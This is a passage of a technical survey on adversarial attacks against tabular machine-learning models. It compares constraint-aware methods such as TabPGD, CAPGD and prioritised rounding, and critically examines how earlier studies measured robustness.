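The 51,000 clauses caught few violations because each clause is easy to satisfy. At k = 1, a clause names one value for every column, and a record passes if it matches any of them. The large set of denial constraints caught every violation but rejected about six in seven real clients. Although FastADC tolerates few violations of any one constraint, different real records break different constraints, so the rejections add up. The researchers used the medium set for most of their attacks. Sets of the same size accepted 95.4% of real records in a phishing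 dataset and 84.7% in Adult, a dataset for predicting high incomes.

The soundness figures depend on the golden rules, and the bank data had only four. Two overlap, since both require the outcome of the previous campaign to be "unknown" for a client the bank had not contacted before, and one adds the converse. The other two require students to be single and no older than 35, and administrative staff to have a secondary education. Married students and administrative staff with degrees exist, even if this dataset contains few or none, so part of the score comes from rejecting people who are unusual but possible. The test also breaks each golden rule with a randomly drawn value, which probably makes many violations easier to detect than the small changes an attack makes.

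The choice of rule set had a large effect on the measured vulnerability. Against the same model, Ben-Tov and colleagues' attack found valid, misclassified versions of about 78% of the bank records with a rule set whose F1-score was 13%, and about 30% with one that scored 80%. Some of the drop reflects the better rules rejecting more impossible records, but they also reject more than a tenth of the real ones. An evaluator who reports results under learned constraints should also report the completeness of those constraints. Higher measured soundness may not help in practice either. When the researchers tried to build real phishing pages from their altered records, the mined constraints did not increase the number they could build.

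### Staying close to the data

Some attacks use no explicit relations and try to keep the altered record similar to real ones. Mathov, Levy and colleagues (2020), in *Not All Datasets Are Born Equal*, call an altered record x* consistent if

P( X = x* | y ) > ε

Here ε is a probability threshold, not the perturbation budget, and y is the record's correct class. A record with a birth year later than the death year fails this test. Conditioning on y requires the record to be plausible for its own class, so a bad loan should still look like a bad loan. Mathov and colleagues treat immutable features separately and forbid changes to them.

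The true probabilities are unknown, so a neural network has to learn a substitute. An autoencoder, for example, compresses each record into a short list of numbers, called the latent code, and learns to rebuild the record from it. The code is too short to store every feature separately, which pushes the network to use relations between features. A variational autoencoder also arranges the codes so that a randomly drawn code produces a plausible new record.

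The data manifold is the region of feature space where real records lie. An on-manifold attack searches that region for adversarial examples, for instance by changing a record's latent code and converting it back into a record. In principle, every code the attack tries yields a plausible record.

Mathov and colleagues use the latent space as part of a surrogate. They first train a network that embeds records in a continuous space, then train a classifier on the embedded records to imitate the target model. The attack searches for a record that changes the surrogate's prediction, stays close to the original in the embedded space, and differs from it in few features. From tests on three datasets, they concluded that models for mixed tabular data are as vulnerable as models for images. They treated plausible records as valid, and a stricter standard could change this conclusion.

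Generative models can also produce adversarial examples directly. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains two networks against each other: a generator makes synthetic records from random noise, and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. Dyrmishi, Stoian and colleagues (2024), in *Deep generative models as an adversarial attack strategy for tabular machine learning*, adapted three GANs and a variational autoencoder by feeding them real records instead of noise. They trained each model to minimize

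L_DGM − α · L_adv + β · L_pert

The first term is the model's usual loss, which rewards realistic output. L_adv is the target classifier's loss, and it has a minus sign because the attacker wants it to be high. L_pert is the size of the change. The weights α and β set the balance between fooling the classifier and staying close to the original.

The appeal of this approach is speed. After a few minutes of training, the fastest of the four, based on a GAN called WGAN, generated its altered records in at most 0.16 seconds per dataset. But only the attacks based on WGAN consistently raised the classifiers' error rates, and none of the four did so on WiDS, a dataset of intensive-care patients. On Heloc, a dataset of credit lines, one classifier misclassified 28% of the records without any attack, and the plain WGAN attack raised this to only 31%. Adding a step that repaired broken constraints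 in the output raised it to 93%. This suggests that the plain attack could already fool the classifier but mostly did so with invalid records. The paper gives its distance budget as 0.05 in one place and 0.5 in another, so these rates are hard to compare with those of other studies.

### Why a likely record can break an exact rule

Suppose an autoencoder reconstructs the loan of 10,000 with an instalment of 331.50 instead of 332.14. The error is about 0.2%, and the record looks as plausible as before, but the instalment is off by 64 cents and the tolerance for the repayment formula was half a cent. A generative model learns roughly where real loans lie, while the formula allows only one instalment for each combination of amount, rate and term. A model that generates amounts and instalments with even slight independent errors will almost never satisfy the formula.

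Inequalities are easier to satisfy than equalities, but small errors can break them too. For example, a patient's lowest haemoglobin reading cannot exceed the highest. If the patient had only one blood test, the two values are equal, and a tiny error in either can reverse their order. The risk grows with the number of rules. If each generated record had an independent 15% chance of breaking each of 31 rules, more than 99% of records would break at least one.

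The figure of up to 99% invalid samples in the 2025 review by Dyrmishi and colleagues comes from *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?* (Stoian, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2024). Stoian and colleagues trained five generative models on six datasets and checked the output against known constraints. On WiDS, which has 31 constraints that compare a lowest value with a highest one, two of the models produced 99.9% invalid records. On LCLD, the loan dataset, all of WGAN's records were invalid, but only 3.9% of those from TVAE, a variational autoencoder, were. On a dataset of phishing addresses, the rates ranged from 3.0% to 11.1%.

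So the review's figure is near the top of a very wide range, and it describes ordinary synthetic data, not adversarial examples. The 3.9% for LCLD is not very reassuring either, because Stoian and colleagues checked only four constraints on that dataset, all of them linear (comparing weighted sums of features). The repayment formula multiplies features together, so it cannot have been one of the four.

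### Whether constraints protect models

Sheatsley and colleagues concluded from their experiments that constraints make models more robust. Up to 82% of the records that PGD produced broke the learned clauses. The researchers then made these records valid with a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying logical conditions. On the phishing data, this restored 34% of the model's accuracy. They also designed an attack that changes one feature at a time. It broke fewer clauses, but Ben-Tov and colleagues report that neither attack exceeded a valid success rate of 60.0% on the phishing data.

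Ben-Tov and colleagues learned clauses for the same phishing dataset with the same algorithm, also at k = 1, and reached 87.6%. They concluded that the earlier attacks had been too weak to show how much protection the constraints gave. Their attack, TabPGD, adapts PGD to tables, and an optional extension reduces the number of features it changes. They tested the variants on three datasets, using a solver to enforce the clauses each time:

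| Attack | Phishing | Bank | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 67.1% | 26.9% | 51.2% |
| TabPGD | 82.5% | 88.5% | 82.7% |
| TabPGD, changing fewer features | 87.6% | 87.8% | 83.2% |

Each column uses the same dataset and learned clauses, so the differences within it come from the attack. On the bank data, TabPGD succeeded more than three times as often as ordinary PGD, which on its own would have made the model look well protected.

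The attack does not explain the whole gap between 60.0% and 87.6%, because the two teams' set-ups differed in other ways. Sheatsley and colleagues let the solver change at most 20% of the features, which is two of the ten in the phishing data. Ben-Tov and colleagues allowed up to 50% and searched for the smallest number of features that worked. When the solver could not fix a record, Sheatsley and colleagues counted it as correctly classified, and this happened for about 40% of the records with PGD on the phishing data. The limit on the solver may therefore account for much of the accuracy that the constraints seemed to restore.

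Sheatsley and colleagues also required each feature to stay within the range observed for the record's own class, so an altered phishing site could only take values already seen in phishing sites. Ben-Tov and colleagues required only that a value be permissible for the feature. The two teams also sorted numbers into bins by different methods, so even their learned clauses probably differed. The original code was not public, and when Ben-Tov and colleagues rebuilt the earlier PGD attack, it reached only 32.4%, so they may not have reproduced it faithfully.

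Adding a constraint can only remove options from an attacker, so Sheatsley and colleagues were right that constraints cannot make a model easier to attack. But a failed attack gives only an upper limit on how much the constraints help. They chose the most permissive clauses to model the worst case, but a worst-case test also needs the strongest available attack. The clauses may also have been too weak to offer much protection, since clauses of this kind caught only 7.9% of violations on the bank data. Ben-Tov and colleagues' own attack succeeded on fewer than a third of the bank records against the medium set of denial constraints, which caught 75.1% of violations.

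## Changing categorical, one-hot and integer features

Ben-Tov and colleagues attribute much of TabPGD's advantage over ordinary PGD to how it handles different kinds of features. A loan amount can change by any small sum, but a loan term must jump from 36 months to 60, and a count of accounts must change by whole numbers, such as from 12 to 11. Ordinary PGD cannot make these jumps, so an evaluator has to add a method for making them.

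### Why gradients mislead on discrete features

Suppose a lender records a loan's purpose as car, medical or business, so a car loan has the one-hot block (1, 0, 0). Suppose the gradient of the model's loss over these three columns is (0.1, 0.6, 0.4). Switching to medical lowers the first column by 1 and raises the second by 1, so the estimated increase in loss from the gradient is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. For a switch to business, the estimate is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3.

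If the loss were a linear function of the columns, both predictions would be exact. A neural network's loss is curved, and the gradient describes it only very close to (1, 0, 0). The true values might be these:

| Block | Purpose | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | Car | 0.70 |
| (0.9, 0.1, 0) | None that exists | 0.74 |
| (0, 1, 0) | Medical | 0.65 |
| (0, 0, 1) | Business | 0.95 |

A small step towards medical raises the loss, as predicted, but the full switch lowers it, so the attacker should have chosen business. Training doesn't prevent this, because no training row has fractional values like (0.9, 0.1, 0).

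Some tables store categories as numbers in a single column. Ordinal codes have a meaningful order, such as education levels from 1 to 16, and an attack can treat them as integers. Nominal codes are arbitrary labels. If 1 means car, 2 medical and 3 business, a gradient towards higher values pushes the attack towards business only because of the numbering, and an attack that moves one unit at a time has to pass through medical to get from car to business. The evaluator should therefore declare nominal columns categorical. Education should not be treated as nominal, because a jump from the lowest level to the highest would then count as no larger a change than a single step.

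### Rounding at the end

The simplest approach is to run the attack as if every feature were continuous and then round the result. Suppose an applicant with 12 open accounts has a default score of 0.52, just above the rejection threshold of 0.5, and each account removed lowers the score by 0.05. The attack stops at 11.55 accounts, where the score is 0.4975. Rounding to the nearest integer returns the applicant to 12 accounts and a score of 0.52, which undoes the misclassification. Rounding in the direction of the change gives 11 accounts and a score of 0.47.

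Rounding in the direction of the change makes the change larger, here 1 instead of 0.45, so the record may end up over budget. If the number of accounts runs from 0 to 50 and ε is 0.01 of the range, the attack can change it by at most half an account, so no whole-number change fits. On a curved model, going further can also push the score back up. The evaluator therefore has to rerun the model, the distance check and the constraint checks on the rounded record. With only a few integer features, the attack can try every combination of rounding up and down, which takes 1,024 trials for ten features.

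Binary features are the hardest to round, because every change has to cover the whole range. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, compared three rounding methods on a dataset of 23,196 Android apps. They described each app by 10,000 binary features, which record whether it contains a particular permission, system call or other element. Deterministic rounding turns values of 0.5 or more into 1 and the rest into 0. Randomised rounding treats the value as a probability, so 0.7 becomes 1 seven times out of ten. Their own method, prioritised rounding, has four steps:

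1. Measure how far the attack moved each feature from its original value.
2. Ignore changes below a small threshold, and sort the others from largest to smallest.
3. Starting from the original record, make the largest change in full. The feature becomes 1 if the attack raised it and 0 if the attack lowered it.
4. Run the model. Stop if it now classifies the app as benign, and otherwise make the next change.

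Suppose an attack raises three features from 0 to 0.45, 0.40 and 0.10, and setting the first two to 1 would be enough to fool the model. Deterministic rounding returns all three to 0. Randomised rounding has an 18% chance of setting both of the first two to 1. Prioritised rounding sets the first to 1, then the second, and stops there because the model is now fooled.

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi applied these methods to the output of two attacks. The Carlini–Wagner attack minimizes the L2 distance, which tends to produce many small changes, while σ-zero minimizes the number of changed features. The table shows the share of malware samples that evaded detection. "Older" means the better of deterministic and randomised rounding.

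| Model | Carlini–Wagner, older | Carlini–Wagner, prioritised | σ-zero, older | σ-zero, prioritised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 49.5% | 100% | 94.9% | 100% |
| AT-rFGSM | 26.1% | 68.4% | 78.6% | 86.0% |
| AT-MaxMA | 37.2% | 65.4% | 81.3% | 92.6% |
| PAD-SMA | 8.3% | 36.8% | 69.9% | 79.6% |

With the older methods, an evaluator using Carlini–Wagner would have concluded that PAD-SMA stops more than nine attacks in ten.

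The researchers also built an attack, σ-binary, that applies prioritised rounding at every iteration and keeps the best binary record. It evaded PAD-SMA for 94.6% of samples when it could change any number of features, and for 36.3% with fewer than ten changes. In earlier tests, 15 gradient attacks had succeeded less than 17% of the time. Better rounding explains only part of this difference, since σ-zero reached 69.9% with an older rounding method. The new tests ran each attack for 10,000 iterations and tuned it to each defence, which probably explains much of the rest. All these rates are for altered feature vectors, which the researchers did not turn into working apps.

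### Keeping the largest entry, and two numerical traps

Rounding the columns of a one-hot block separately can leave the record with no category, as when (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) becomes (0, 0, 0). The usual fix is to set the largest entry to 1 and the others to 0, so that (0.3, 0.45, 0.25) becomes (0, 1, 0). This always gives a valid category, but with a small perturbation budget it is always the original one.

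Suppose an L∞ budget lets each entry move by at most 0.1 from its original value. Starting from (1, 0, 0), the attack can get no further than (0.9, 0.1, 0.1). The first entry is still the largest, so the loan remains a car loan after any number of iterations. In general, a budget of ε lets the original category's entry fall to 1 − ε and another rise to ε, so the category changes only if ε exceeds 0.5. Even without a budget, the category stays the same if the attack restores the one-hot form after every step and the steps are smaller than 0.5, because each restoration returns the entries to (1, 0, 0).

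The second trap is the one mentioned earlier, in which a single switch exceeds an L2 budget of 0.5. The cost of moving from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0) depends on the measure:

| Measure | Cost of one switch |
|---|---|
| L1 | 2 |
| L2 | √2, about 1.41 |
| L∞ | 1 |
| Number of encoded columns changed | 2 |
| Number of original features changed | 1 |

Multiplying the one-hot columns by a constant c before measuring distance changes the L2 distance of a category switch to c√2, which fits a budget of 0.5 only if c is at most about 0.35. Standardizing the columns increases the distance. If 75% of loans run for 36 months and the rest for 60, each term column has a standard deviation of 0.433, and switching the term produces a distance of about 3.27. The distance is even larger for rare categories. If a category appears in 1% of loans, its column has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so switching to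 it changes that column by about 10.

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* uses an L2 budget of 0.5 and one-hot encodes the categories of LCLD. Simonetto and colleagues chose L2 because they considered it suitable for both numerical and categorical features. If they computed the distance on unscaled 0s and 1s, no attack within this budget could have switched a category, and the LCLD results would describe only changes to the other features. Anyone reusing the budget should check in the code how the one-hot columns are scaled. TabPGD doesn't have this problem because its budget doesn't apply to categories.

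### TabPGD

TabPGD uses the gradient in a different way for each type of feature. A continuous or integer feature i moves by

α · Rᵢ · sgn(gᵢ)

where gᵢ is the gradient for that feature and Rᵢ is its range. The total change cannot exceed ε · Rᵢ. Ben-Tov and colleagues set ε to 1/30 and α to a hundredth of that. If loan amounts span 30,000, each step moves the amount by 10, up to a total of 1,000. If incomes span 150,000, the step is 50 and the limit is 5,000. A single step size in the original units would be too small for one feature or too large for another.

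For a categorical feature, TabPGD sums each one-hot column's gradients over all the steps so far and selects the category with the largest total. In the loan example, the first gradient of (0.1, 0.6, 0.4) selects medical. If the next gradient, computed for a medical loan, is (0.2, −0.5, 0.3), the totals become (0.3, 0.1, 0.7) and the attack moves to business. The running total keeps progress that would otherwise be lost when the attack restores the one-hot form, and the model only ever receives whole categories.

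TabNet, a neural network for tables, represents each category by an embedding, a short list of learned numbers. To attack it, Ben-Tov and colleagues moved the embedding along the gradient and then chose the category with the nearest embedding.

TabPGD rounds integers to the nearest whole number during the attack. At these settings, a step is 1/3,000 of the range, which is less than half a unit for any feature with a range below 1,500. The software therefore has to carry the unrounded value over to the next step, or such a feature will never change. The budget can also prevent any change, as in the √2 trap. At ε = 1/30, a feature needs a range of at least 30 for a one-unit change to fit, so an education level coded from 1 to 16 could not change.

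Since ε does not limit changes to categorical features, TabPGD could change all of them. The variant that changes fewer features runs TabPGD repeatedly. After each run, it freezes the feature that contributed least, measured as the gradient times the change, divided by the feature's range. This reduced the number of changed features by up to half. On the phishing data, 77.7% of this variant's records were misclassified and satisfied the learned clauses before the solver made any repairs, compared with 3.3% for ordinary PGD.

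### Learning a distribution over categories

*Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack and Adversarial Training* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2022) applies gradient ascent to category probabilities instead of to the record. Each feature i has a list of probabilities πᵢ, one for each category. The attack adjusts these probabilities to raise the expected loss of records sampled from them, then samples actual records, in which each feature has exactly one category.

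A random draw has no gradient, so during the ascent they replace it with an approximation called Gumbel-softmax:

x′ᵢⱼ = exp((log πᵢⱼ + gⱼ) / τ) / Σₖ exp((log πᵢₖ + gₖ) / τ)

Here x′ᵢⱼ is the entry for category j of feature i, and each gⱼ is a random number from a fixed distribution (in TabPGD, g is a gradient). When the temperature τ is low, nearly all the weight falls on one category, as in a real draw, but the result still changes smoothly with π. *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (2018) had already used this approximation to train an attack in advance on a whole dataset, which avoids a slow search for each record.

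The budget limits the number of features changed, so each switch to another category counts as 1. If pᵢ is the probability that feature i keeps its original category, the expected number of changes is the sum of 1 − pᵢ. Xu and colleagues instead penalize the sum of −log pᵢ when it exceeds a threshold. The terms 1 − pᵢ and −log pᵢ are almost equal when pᵢ is close to 1, but at pᵢ = 0.01 they are 0.99 and 4.6, so the threshold can't be read as a number of features. Xu and colleagues therefore try several thresholds, draw 100 records for each, and accept any record that is misclassified and within the budget.

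One test used IPS, a dataset of network-attack reports with 20 features and 1,103 possible values for each. With up to five changes, the attack succeeded for 96.6% of records in about 15 seconds, while a greedy search reached 91.2% in 43 seconds. With two changes, an exhaustive search over the most influential features succeeded slightly more often than the attack (81.2% against 80.5%) but took 2,028 seconds instead of 14. With three changes, the exhaustive search had not finished after ten hours. The attack loses its speed advantage when features have few values. On gene sequences with five values per feature, it took about three seconds and the greedy search took under one, although the greedy search still succeeded less often.

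The method is not guaranteed to find the best change, and it needs a model with gradients. It also draws each feature independently, so related features can end up inconsistent.

### Greedy search and its guarantees

A greedy search tries every allowed single change, keeps the one that helps most, and repeats. On IPS the first round alone takes about 22,000 trials. The method has a performance guarantee if changes have diminishing returns (submodularity), meaning that a change never helps more after other changes than it would have before them. In *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018) proved this property for some text classifiers under a simplifying assumption, so a greedy attack on these achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible gain.

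The drop in score that a greedy search guarantees may not be enough to fool the model. If the best three changes would lower a score by 0.30 and the record needs a drop of 0.25, the search is guaranteed a drop of only 0.19. The condition for this guarantee also fails when two changes work only in combination, because neither lowers the score when made first.

Orsini, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *AdvCat*, extended the guarantee to smooth classifiers in general. Earlier proofs required all the model's parameters to be non-negative, which is unrealistic for a trained network. Let m be the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class, so m lies between −1 and 0 while the model is right. Their bound is:

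|m_greedy| ≤ e^(−γ) + (1 − e^(−γ)) · |m_best|

The number γ measures how close the problem is to having diminishing returns. If the best set of changes brings the record exactly to the decision boundary (m_best = 0), the greedy search may stop at −0.37 when γ = 1 and at −0.90 when γ = 0.1, so the guarantee is very weak when γ is small. The proof does not cover tree ensembles, because their scores change in jumps.

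The greedy search in this proof also tries each new change together with every subset of the earlier ones, so the computation roughly doubles with each feature changed. *Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-dimensional Categorical Inputs* (Bao, Han and colleagues, 2022) avoids this with an attack called FEAT, which ranks the features by gradient and searches only the top few. FEAT chooses among these with a multi-armed bandit rule, which balances features that have worked well against those it has rarely tried. It ranks the features again after a number of rounds equal to a third of the budget. Bao and colleagues compared FEAT on IPS with the full greedy search and with a 2020 attack by Wang and colleagues, which runs the greedy search on the top-ranked features only. Each attack could change five features.

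| Attack | Success | Seconds per record |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, all features | 80% | 136 |
| Greedy, top-ranked features | 77% | 1.99 |
| FEAT | 92% | 0.28 |

They also report that FEAT needed only 111 queries to the model. This is hard to reconcile with their own formula, in which trying the values of a single feature takes 1,103 queries, so the running times are probably the safer comparison.

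FEAT's guarantee limits regret, the total reward lost by not choosing the best feature in every round. The bound grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, but it assumes that the reward for changing a feature has a stable distribution. In an attack, the reward shifts as other features change. Bao and colleagues acknowledge having no proof for this case and rely on the rewards staying fairly stable for a few rounds. Low regret also doesn't ensure that the attack fools the model.

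### Graph search for the cheapest change

*Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees* (Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues, 2018) finds the lowest-cost change that fools the model. It treats each possible record as a point in a graph and each allowed change as a link with a cost. The A* algorithm searches this graph, always continuing from the record with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated remaining cost. If the estimate never exceeds the true remaining cost, the first record A* selects that fools the model is the one with the lowest cost.

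For a linear model, the distance to the decision boundary is such an estimate. In L1, it equals the required change in score divided by the largest absolute weight. If the score must fall by 1.2 and the largest absolute weight is 0.5, the distance is 2.4. Switching one category moves the input by 2 in L1, so no single switch can cross the boundary.

The guarantee holds only if the weight of each link is the distance between the two records and the search runs to completion. It also covers only the changes in the graph, so an attacker who can make other changes might succeed with a smaller total change.

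Kulynych and colleagues tested a linear detector of Twitter bots. They sorted each numerical feature into 20 bins, one-hot encoded the bins, and allowed each change to move a feature only to a neighbouring bin. Moving from bin 3 to bin 7 therefore counts as four changes, which preserves the order that one-hot encoding loses. On average, 2.2 changes made the detector classify a bot as human. The smallest valid perturbation that fooled the detector was up to 26 times as large as the smallest continuous one, so a test that ignores discreteness can make a model look much weaker than it is.

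Multiplying the estimate by a constant speeds up the search but weakens the guarantee. With a factor of 5, the result's cost is guaranteed only to be at most five times the minimum. In the bot test, this made the search about a thousand times faster, and every record it found for the basic attack still had the minimum cost.

For non-linear models, a valid estimate of the remaining cost takes a lot of computation. Kulynych and colleagues suggest approximating it from the gradient, but the approximation can be too high, which removes the guarantee. Simonetto and colleagues tested a version of the graph search limited to 100 iterations. On phishing addresses, it lowered one neural network's accuracy only from 93.6% to 93.2%, while their attack lowered it to 8.9%. The graph search does not handle relations between features, so it may also have fooled the network with records that the evaluation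 rejected as invalid.

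## Gradient attacks that penalise broken constraints

An altered loan can have valid categories and integers and still break the repayment formula. Plain PGD breaks the formula because its loss depends only on the model's prediction. One remedy is to subtract a penalty from that loss for every broken constraint, so that the gradient also leads back towards valid records. Such attacks keep most of PGD, and this kind of reuse is typical of the field. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that 13 of the 19 gradient attacks on tabular data adapt methods designed for images.

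### From rules to penalties

Simonetto and colleagues define a penalty, which is zero when the rule holds, for each form in their constraint grammar:

| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| ω₁ and ω₂ | penalty of ω₁ + penalty of ω₂ |
| ω₁ or ω₂ | the smaller of the two penalties |
| f is one of several values | distance from f to the nearest of them |
| ψ₁ ≤ ψ₂ | max(0, ψ₁ − ψ₂) |
| ψ₁ < ψ₂ | max(0, ψ₁ − ψ₂ + τ) |
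| ψ₁ = ψ₂ | abs(ψ₁ − ψ₂) |

The sum of two penalties is zero only if both rules hold, while the smaller of the two penalties is zero if either rule holds. The function max(0, …) is called a hinge because it is flat up to a point and then rises in a straight line. The tiny constant τ, for example 0.00001, makes the penalty positive when the two sides are equal. Swapping the two sides gives the penalties for ≥ and >.

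Suppose the attack that lowered the loan amount to 9,500 without changing the instalment also left the loan with 12 open accounts but only 11 accounts in total.

| Rule | Calculation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment formula | abs(332.14 − 315.54) | 16.60 |
| Open accounts ≤ total accounts | max(0, 12 − 11) | 1 |
| Term is 36 or 60 months | min(abs(36 − 36), abs(36 − 60)) | 0 |

### Units and slopes

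The penalties add up to 17.60, and the instalment violation makes up 94% of the total. That share reflects the units more than the seriousness of the errors. If the analyst divides instalments by 1,600 and the numbers of accounts by 50, the instalment penalty becomes 0.0104 and the accounts penalty becomes 0.02, about twice as large.

The units also determine how the penalties compare with the model's loss. For a two-class model with a threshold of 0.5, the usual loss (cross-entropy) is about 0.69 at the decision boundary. The gain from fooling the model is negligible compared with a penalty of 17.60, but if the penalty is only 0.03, the attack can gain more by breaking the constraints than by respecting them.

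For an attack that follows gradients, a penalty's slope matters more than its size, and an absolute difference or a hinge has the same slope for small and large violations. Suppose the instalment is already too high, and the model's loss rises with a slope of 3 as the scaled instalment grows. A penalty computed in scaled units has a slope of 1 in the opposite direction, so the net slope is 2 and every step raises the instalment further. If the penalty is computed in original units, its slope is 1,600 and the model's loss has no effect on the direction. PGD keeps only the sign of the net slope, so the steeper of the two slopes alone determines which way the instalment moves.

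A weight on each penalty can correct this, but someone has to choose the weights. Ben-Tov and colleagues used a single weight of 0.1 when they compared the attack described next with their own. Their attack found more valid adversarial examples on all three of their datasets.

### C-PGD

The gradient attack in the 2021 framework of Simonetto and colleagues is constrained projected gradient descent, or C-PGD. Ideally, an attack would maximize the loss over only the valid records within ε of the original. These may form a thin region that gradient steps easily miss, so C-PGD searches the whole ball and maximizes a penalized loss instead:

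L′(x) = l(θ, x, y) − Σᵢ penalty(x, ωᵢ)

The gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients. Putting it into the PGD step gives:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( R( xₜ + α · sgn( ∇ₓ l(θ, xₜ, y) − Σᵢ ∇ₓ penalty(xₜ, ωᵢ) ) ) )

R is a repair operator that recalculates some features so that a broken constraint holds again. The other symbols mean the same as in PGD.

The record with the highest penalised loss, L′, may be invalid. Suppose one altered loan is valid and misclassified, with a loss of 0.9, and another breaks a constraint, with a loss of 1.5 and a penalty of 0.2. Their penalised losses are 0.9 and 1.3, so the attack selects the second loan, which the evaluator must count as a failure.

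C-PGD differentiates only the convex penalties, whose graphs have a single valley, so going downhill always leads towards a valid value. The rule that the term is 36 or 60 months has a penalty with two valleys. This penalty is 0 at 36 months, rises to 12 at 48 and falls back to 0 at 60, so it pushes a 40-month loan back to 36 even if a 60-month term would fool the model. The penalty for the full repayment formula is not convex either, because the formula multiplies features together. C-PGD leaves such rules to the repair operator.

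The way a rule is written can determine whether it counts as linear or non-linear. In CTU-13, the botnet dataset, 34 constraints cap the ratio of bytes to packets at 1,500, and the 2021 paper counts them as non-linear. Multiplying both sides by the number of packets gives "bytes ≤ 1,500 × packets", which is linear and therefore has a convex penalty. The two versions allow the same values for any record with at least one packet.

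A hinge penalty is convex, but it is flat while its constraint holds, so it has no gradient to keep an attack from crossing the limit. A loan with 11 open accounts and 11 accounts in total has no penalty, and the next step can raise open accounts above the total before any gradient counteracts the change.

Equalities are even harder to satisfy. Suppose the rate and term of the 9,500 loan are fixed, and the attack ignores the model's loss and reduces only the instalment penalty. As before, amounts are divided by 40,000, instalments are divided by 1,600 and α = 0.0125. The penalty falls if the amount rises or the instalment falls, so the first step does both and produces a loan of 10,000 with an instalment of 312.14, which is 20.00 too low. The second step reverses both changes and returns to 9,500 and 332.14. The attack then alternates between these two invalid loans forever. Smaller steps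 shrink the error, but α would have to be about 0.000003 to keep it within half a cent.

Simonetto and colleagues attribute C-PGD's failure on CTU-13 to the dataset's many constraints. The 360 constraints add 360 terms to L′, and the gradients of these terms can point in different or even opposite directions. Suppose a traffic record breaks three constraints on the same byte count, two of which require a lower count and one a higher count. If the three penalties are equally steep, the attack lowers the count and worsens the third violation. A valid record may still exist, but reaching it would require changing other features as well.

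Running C-PGD for more iterations barely helped. On LCLD, its valid success rate was 8.88% with 500 iterations, 9.85% with 1,000 and 10.75% with 2,000. On CTU-13, the rate was zero at all three settings.

### CAPGD

In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto and colleagues suspected four faults in C-PGD:

- The step size follows a schedule fixed in advance.
- The attack takes no account of whether the loss is rising.
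- It does not check the constraints between steps, so it can get stuck among invalid records.
- It starts only from the original record.

Their replacement is constrained adaptive PGD, or CAPGD. Its step-size rule and momentum come from Auto-PGD, an attack on image models that Croce and Hein introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020). The user sets only the number of iterations.

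The step size, η, starts at 2ε, which is the full width of the ball. At certain checkpoints, CAPGD halves it if either of two conditions holds:

1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised L′.
2. The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the best L′ has not improved since then.

(The paper's wording reverses the first condition, but its formula agrees with Croce and Hein's.) The attack explores the ball with large early steps, then refines its search in the best region with smaller ones. With 100 iterations, the checkpoints come after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 steps.

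Simonetto and colleagues used only 10 iterations in their main tests, which puts the checkpoints after steps 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. With at most three steps between checkpoints, a single step that fails to raise L′ is enough to halve η, even though so few steps give very little evidence about the trend.

Momentum carries part of the previous movement into the next step:

z = Π( xₜ + η · ∇L′(xₜ) )

xₜ₊₁ = R( Π( xₜ + 0.75 · (z − xₜ) + 0.25 · (xₜ − xₜ₋₁) ) )

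If the gradient step would raise a scaled loan amount by 0.04 and the previous step lowered it by 0.02, the amount rises by 0.75 × 0.04 − 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.025. Combining the steps this way dampens back-and-forth movement like that of the two alternating loans.

CAPGD deals with the fourth fault by running once from the original record and once from a random point in the ball. The random start helps if every path from the original leads to invalid records. It also helps if the model is so confident that its gradient is zero. In that case, an attack starting from the original would have no gradient to follow, because the original is valid and has no penalty.

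CAPGD only partly addresses the third fault. It repairs certain equalities after every step, but this does not ensure that the other relations hold. It also returns the record with the highest L′, which may be invalid, as in the example of the two loans. A reimplementation can avoid this by storing the best record that is both valid and misclassified. Auto-PGD restarts from its best point whenever it halves the step size, but the published pseudo-code for CAPGD omits this.

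*Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) found that CAPGD can break constraints more severely than plain PGD. On a version of LCLD with six relations, CAPGD lowered robust accuracy to 30.8% and PGD to 46.6%, but the sum of squared violations was 157.8 for CAPGD and 29.9 for PGD. Squaring exaggerates the effect of units, since an error of about 12.6 in one relation would produce 157.8. The result is a good reason to check CAPGD's output, but it doesn't show that CAPGD produces fewer valid records than PGD.

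### How much CAPGD improved on earlier attacks

Simonetto and colleagues compared CAPGD with C-PGD and LowProFool, the 2019 attack on loan applications, using an L2 budget of 0.5. They attacked five neural networks on each of four datasets. Two of the networks, STG and TabNet, appeared earlier in this report. Of the other three, TabTransformer learns representations of categories that depend on the rest of the record, RLN learns how strongly to restrain each weight, and VIME first trains on unlabelled records.

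Each cell below gives the robust accuracy under C-PGD, then under CAPGD, in per cent. A lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Network | Phishing addresses | LCLD | WiDS (intensive care) | CTU-13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 91.9 → 10.9 | 69.5 → 27.1 | 75.2 → 48.0 | 95.3 → 95.3 |
| RLN | 92.8 → 12.6 | 68.3 → 0.2 | 77.3 → 61.8 | 97.8 → 97.8 |
| VIME | 90.7 → 56.3 | 67.0 → 2.6 | 71.5 → 51.4 | 95.1 → 95.1 |
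| STG | 93.3 → 72.6 | 66.4 → 55.5 | 77.5 → 65.1 | 95.3 → 95.3 |
| TabNet | 88.5 → 19.3 | 67.4 → 6.3 | 76.0 → 10.2 | 96.1 → 96.1 |

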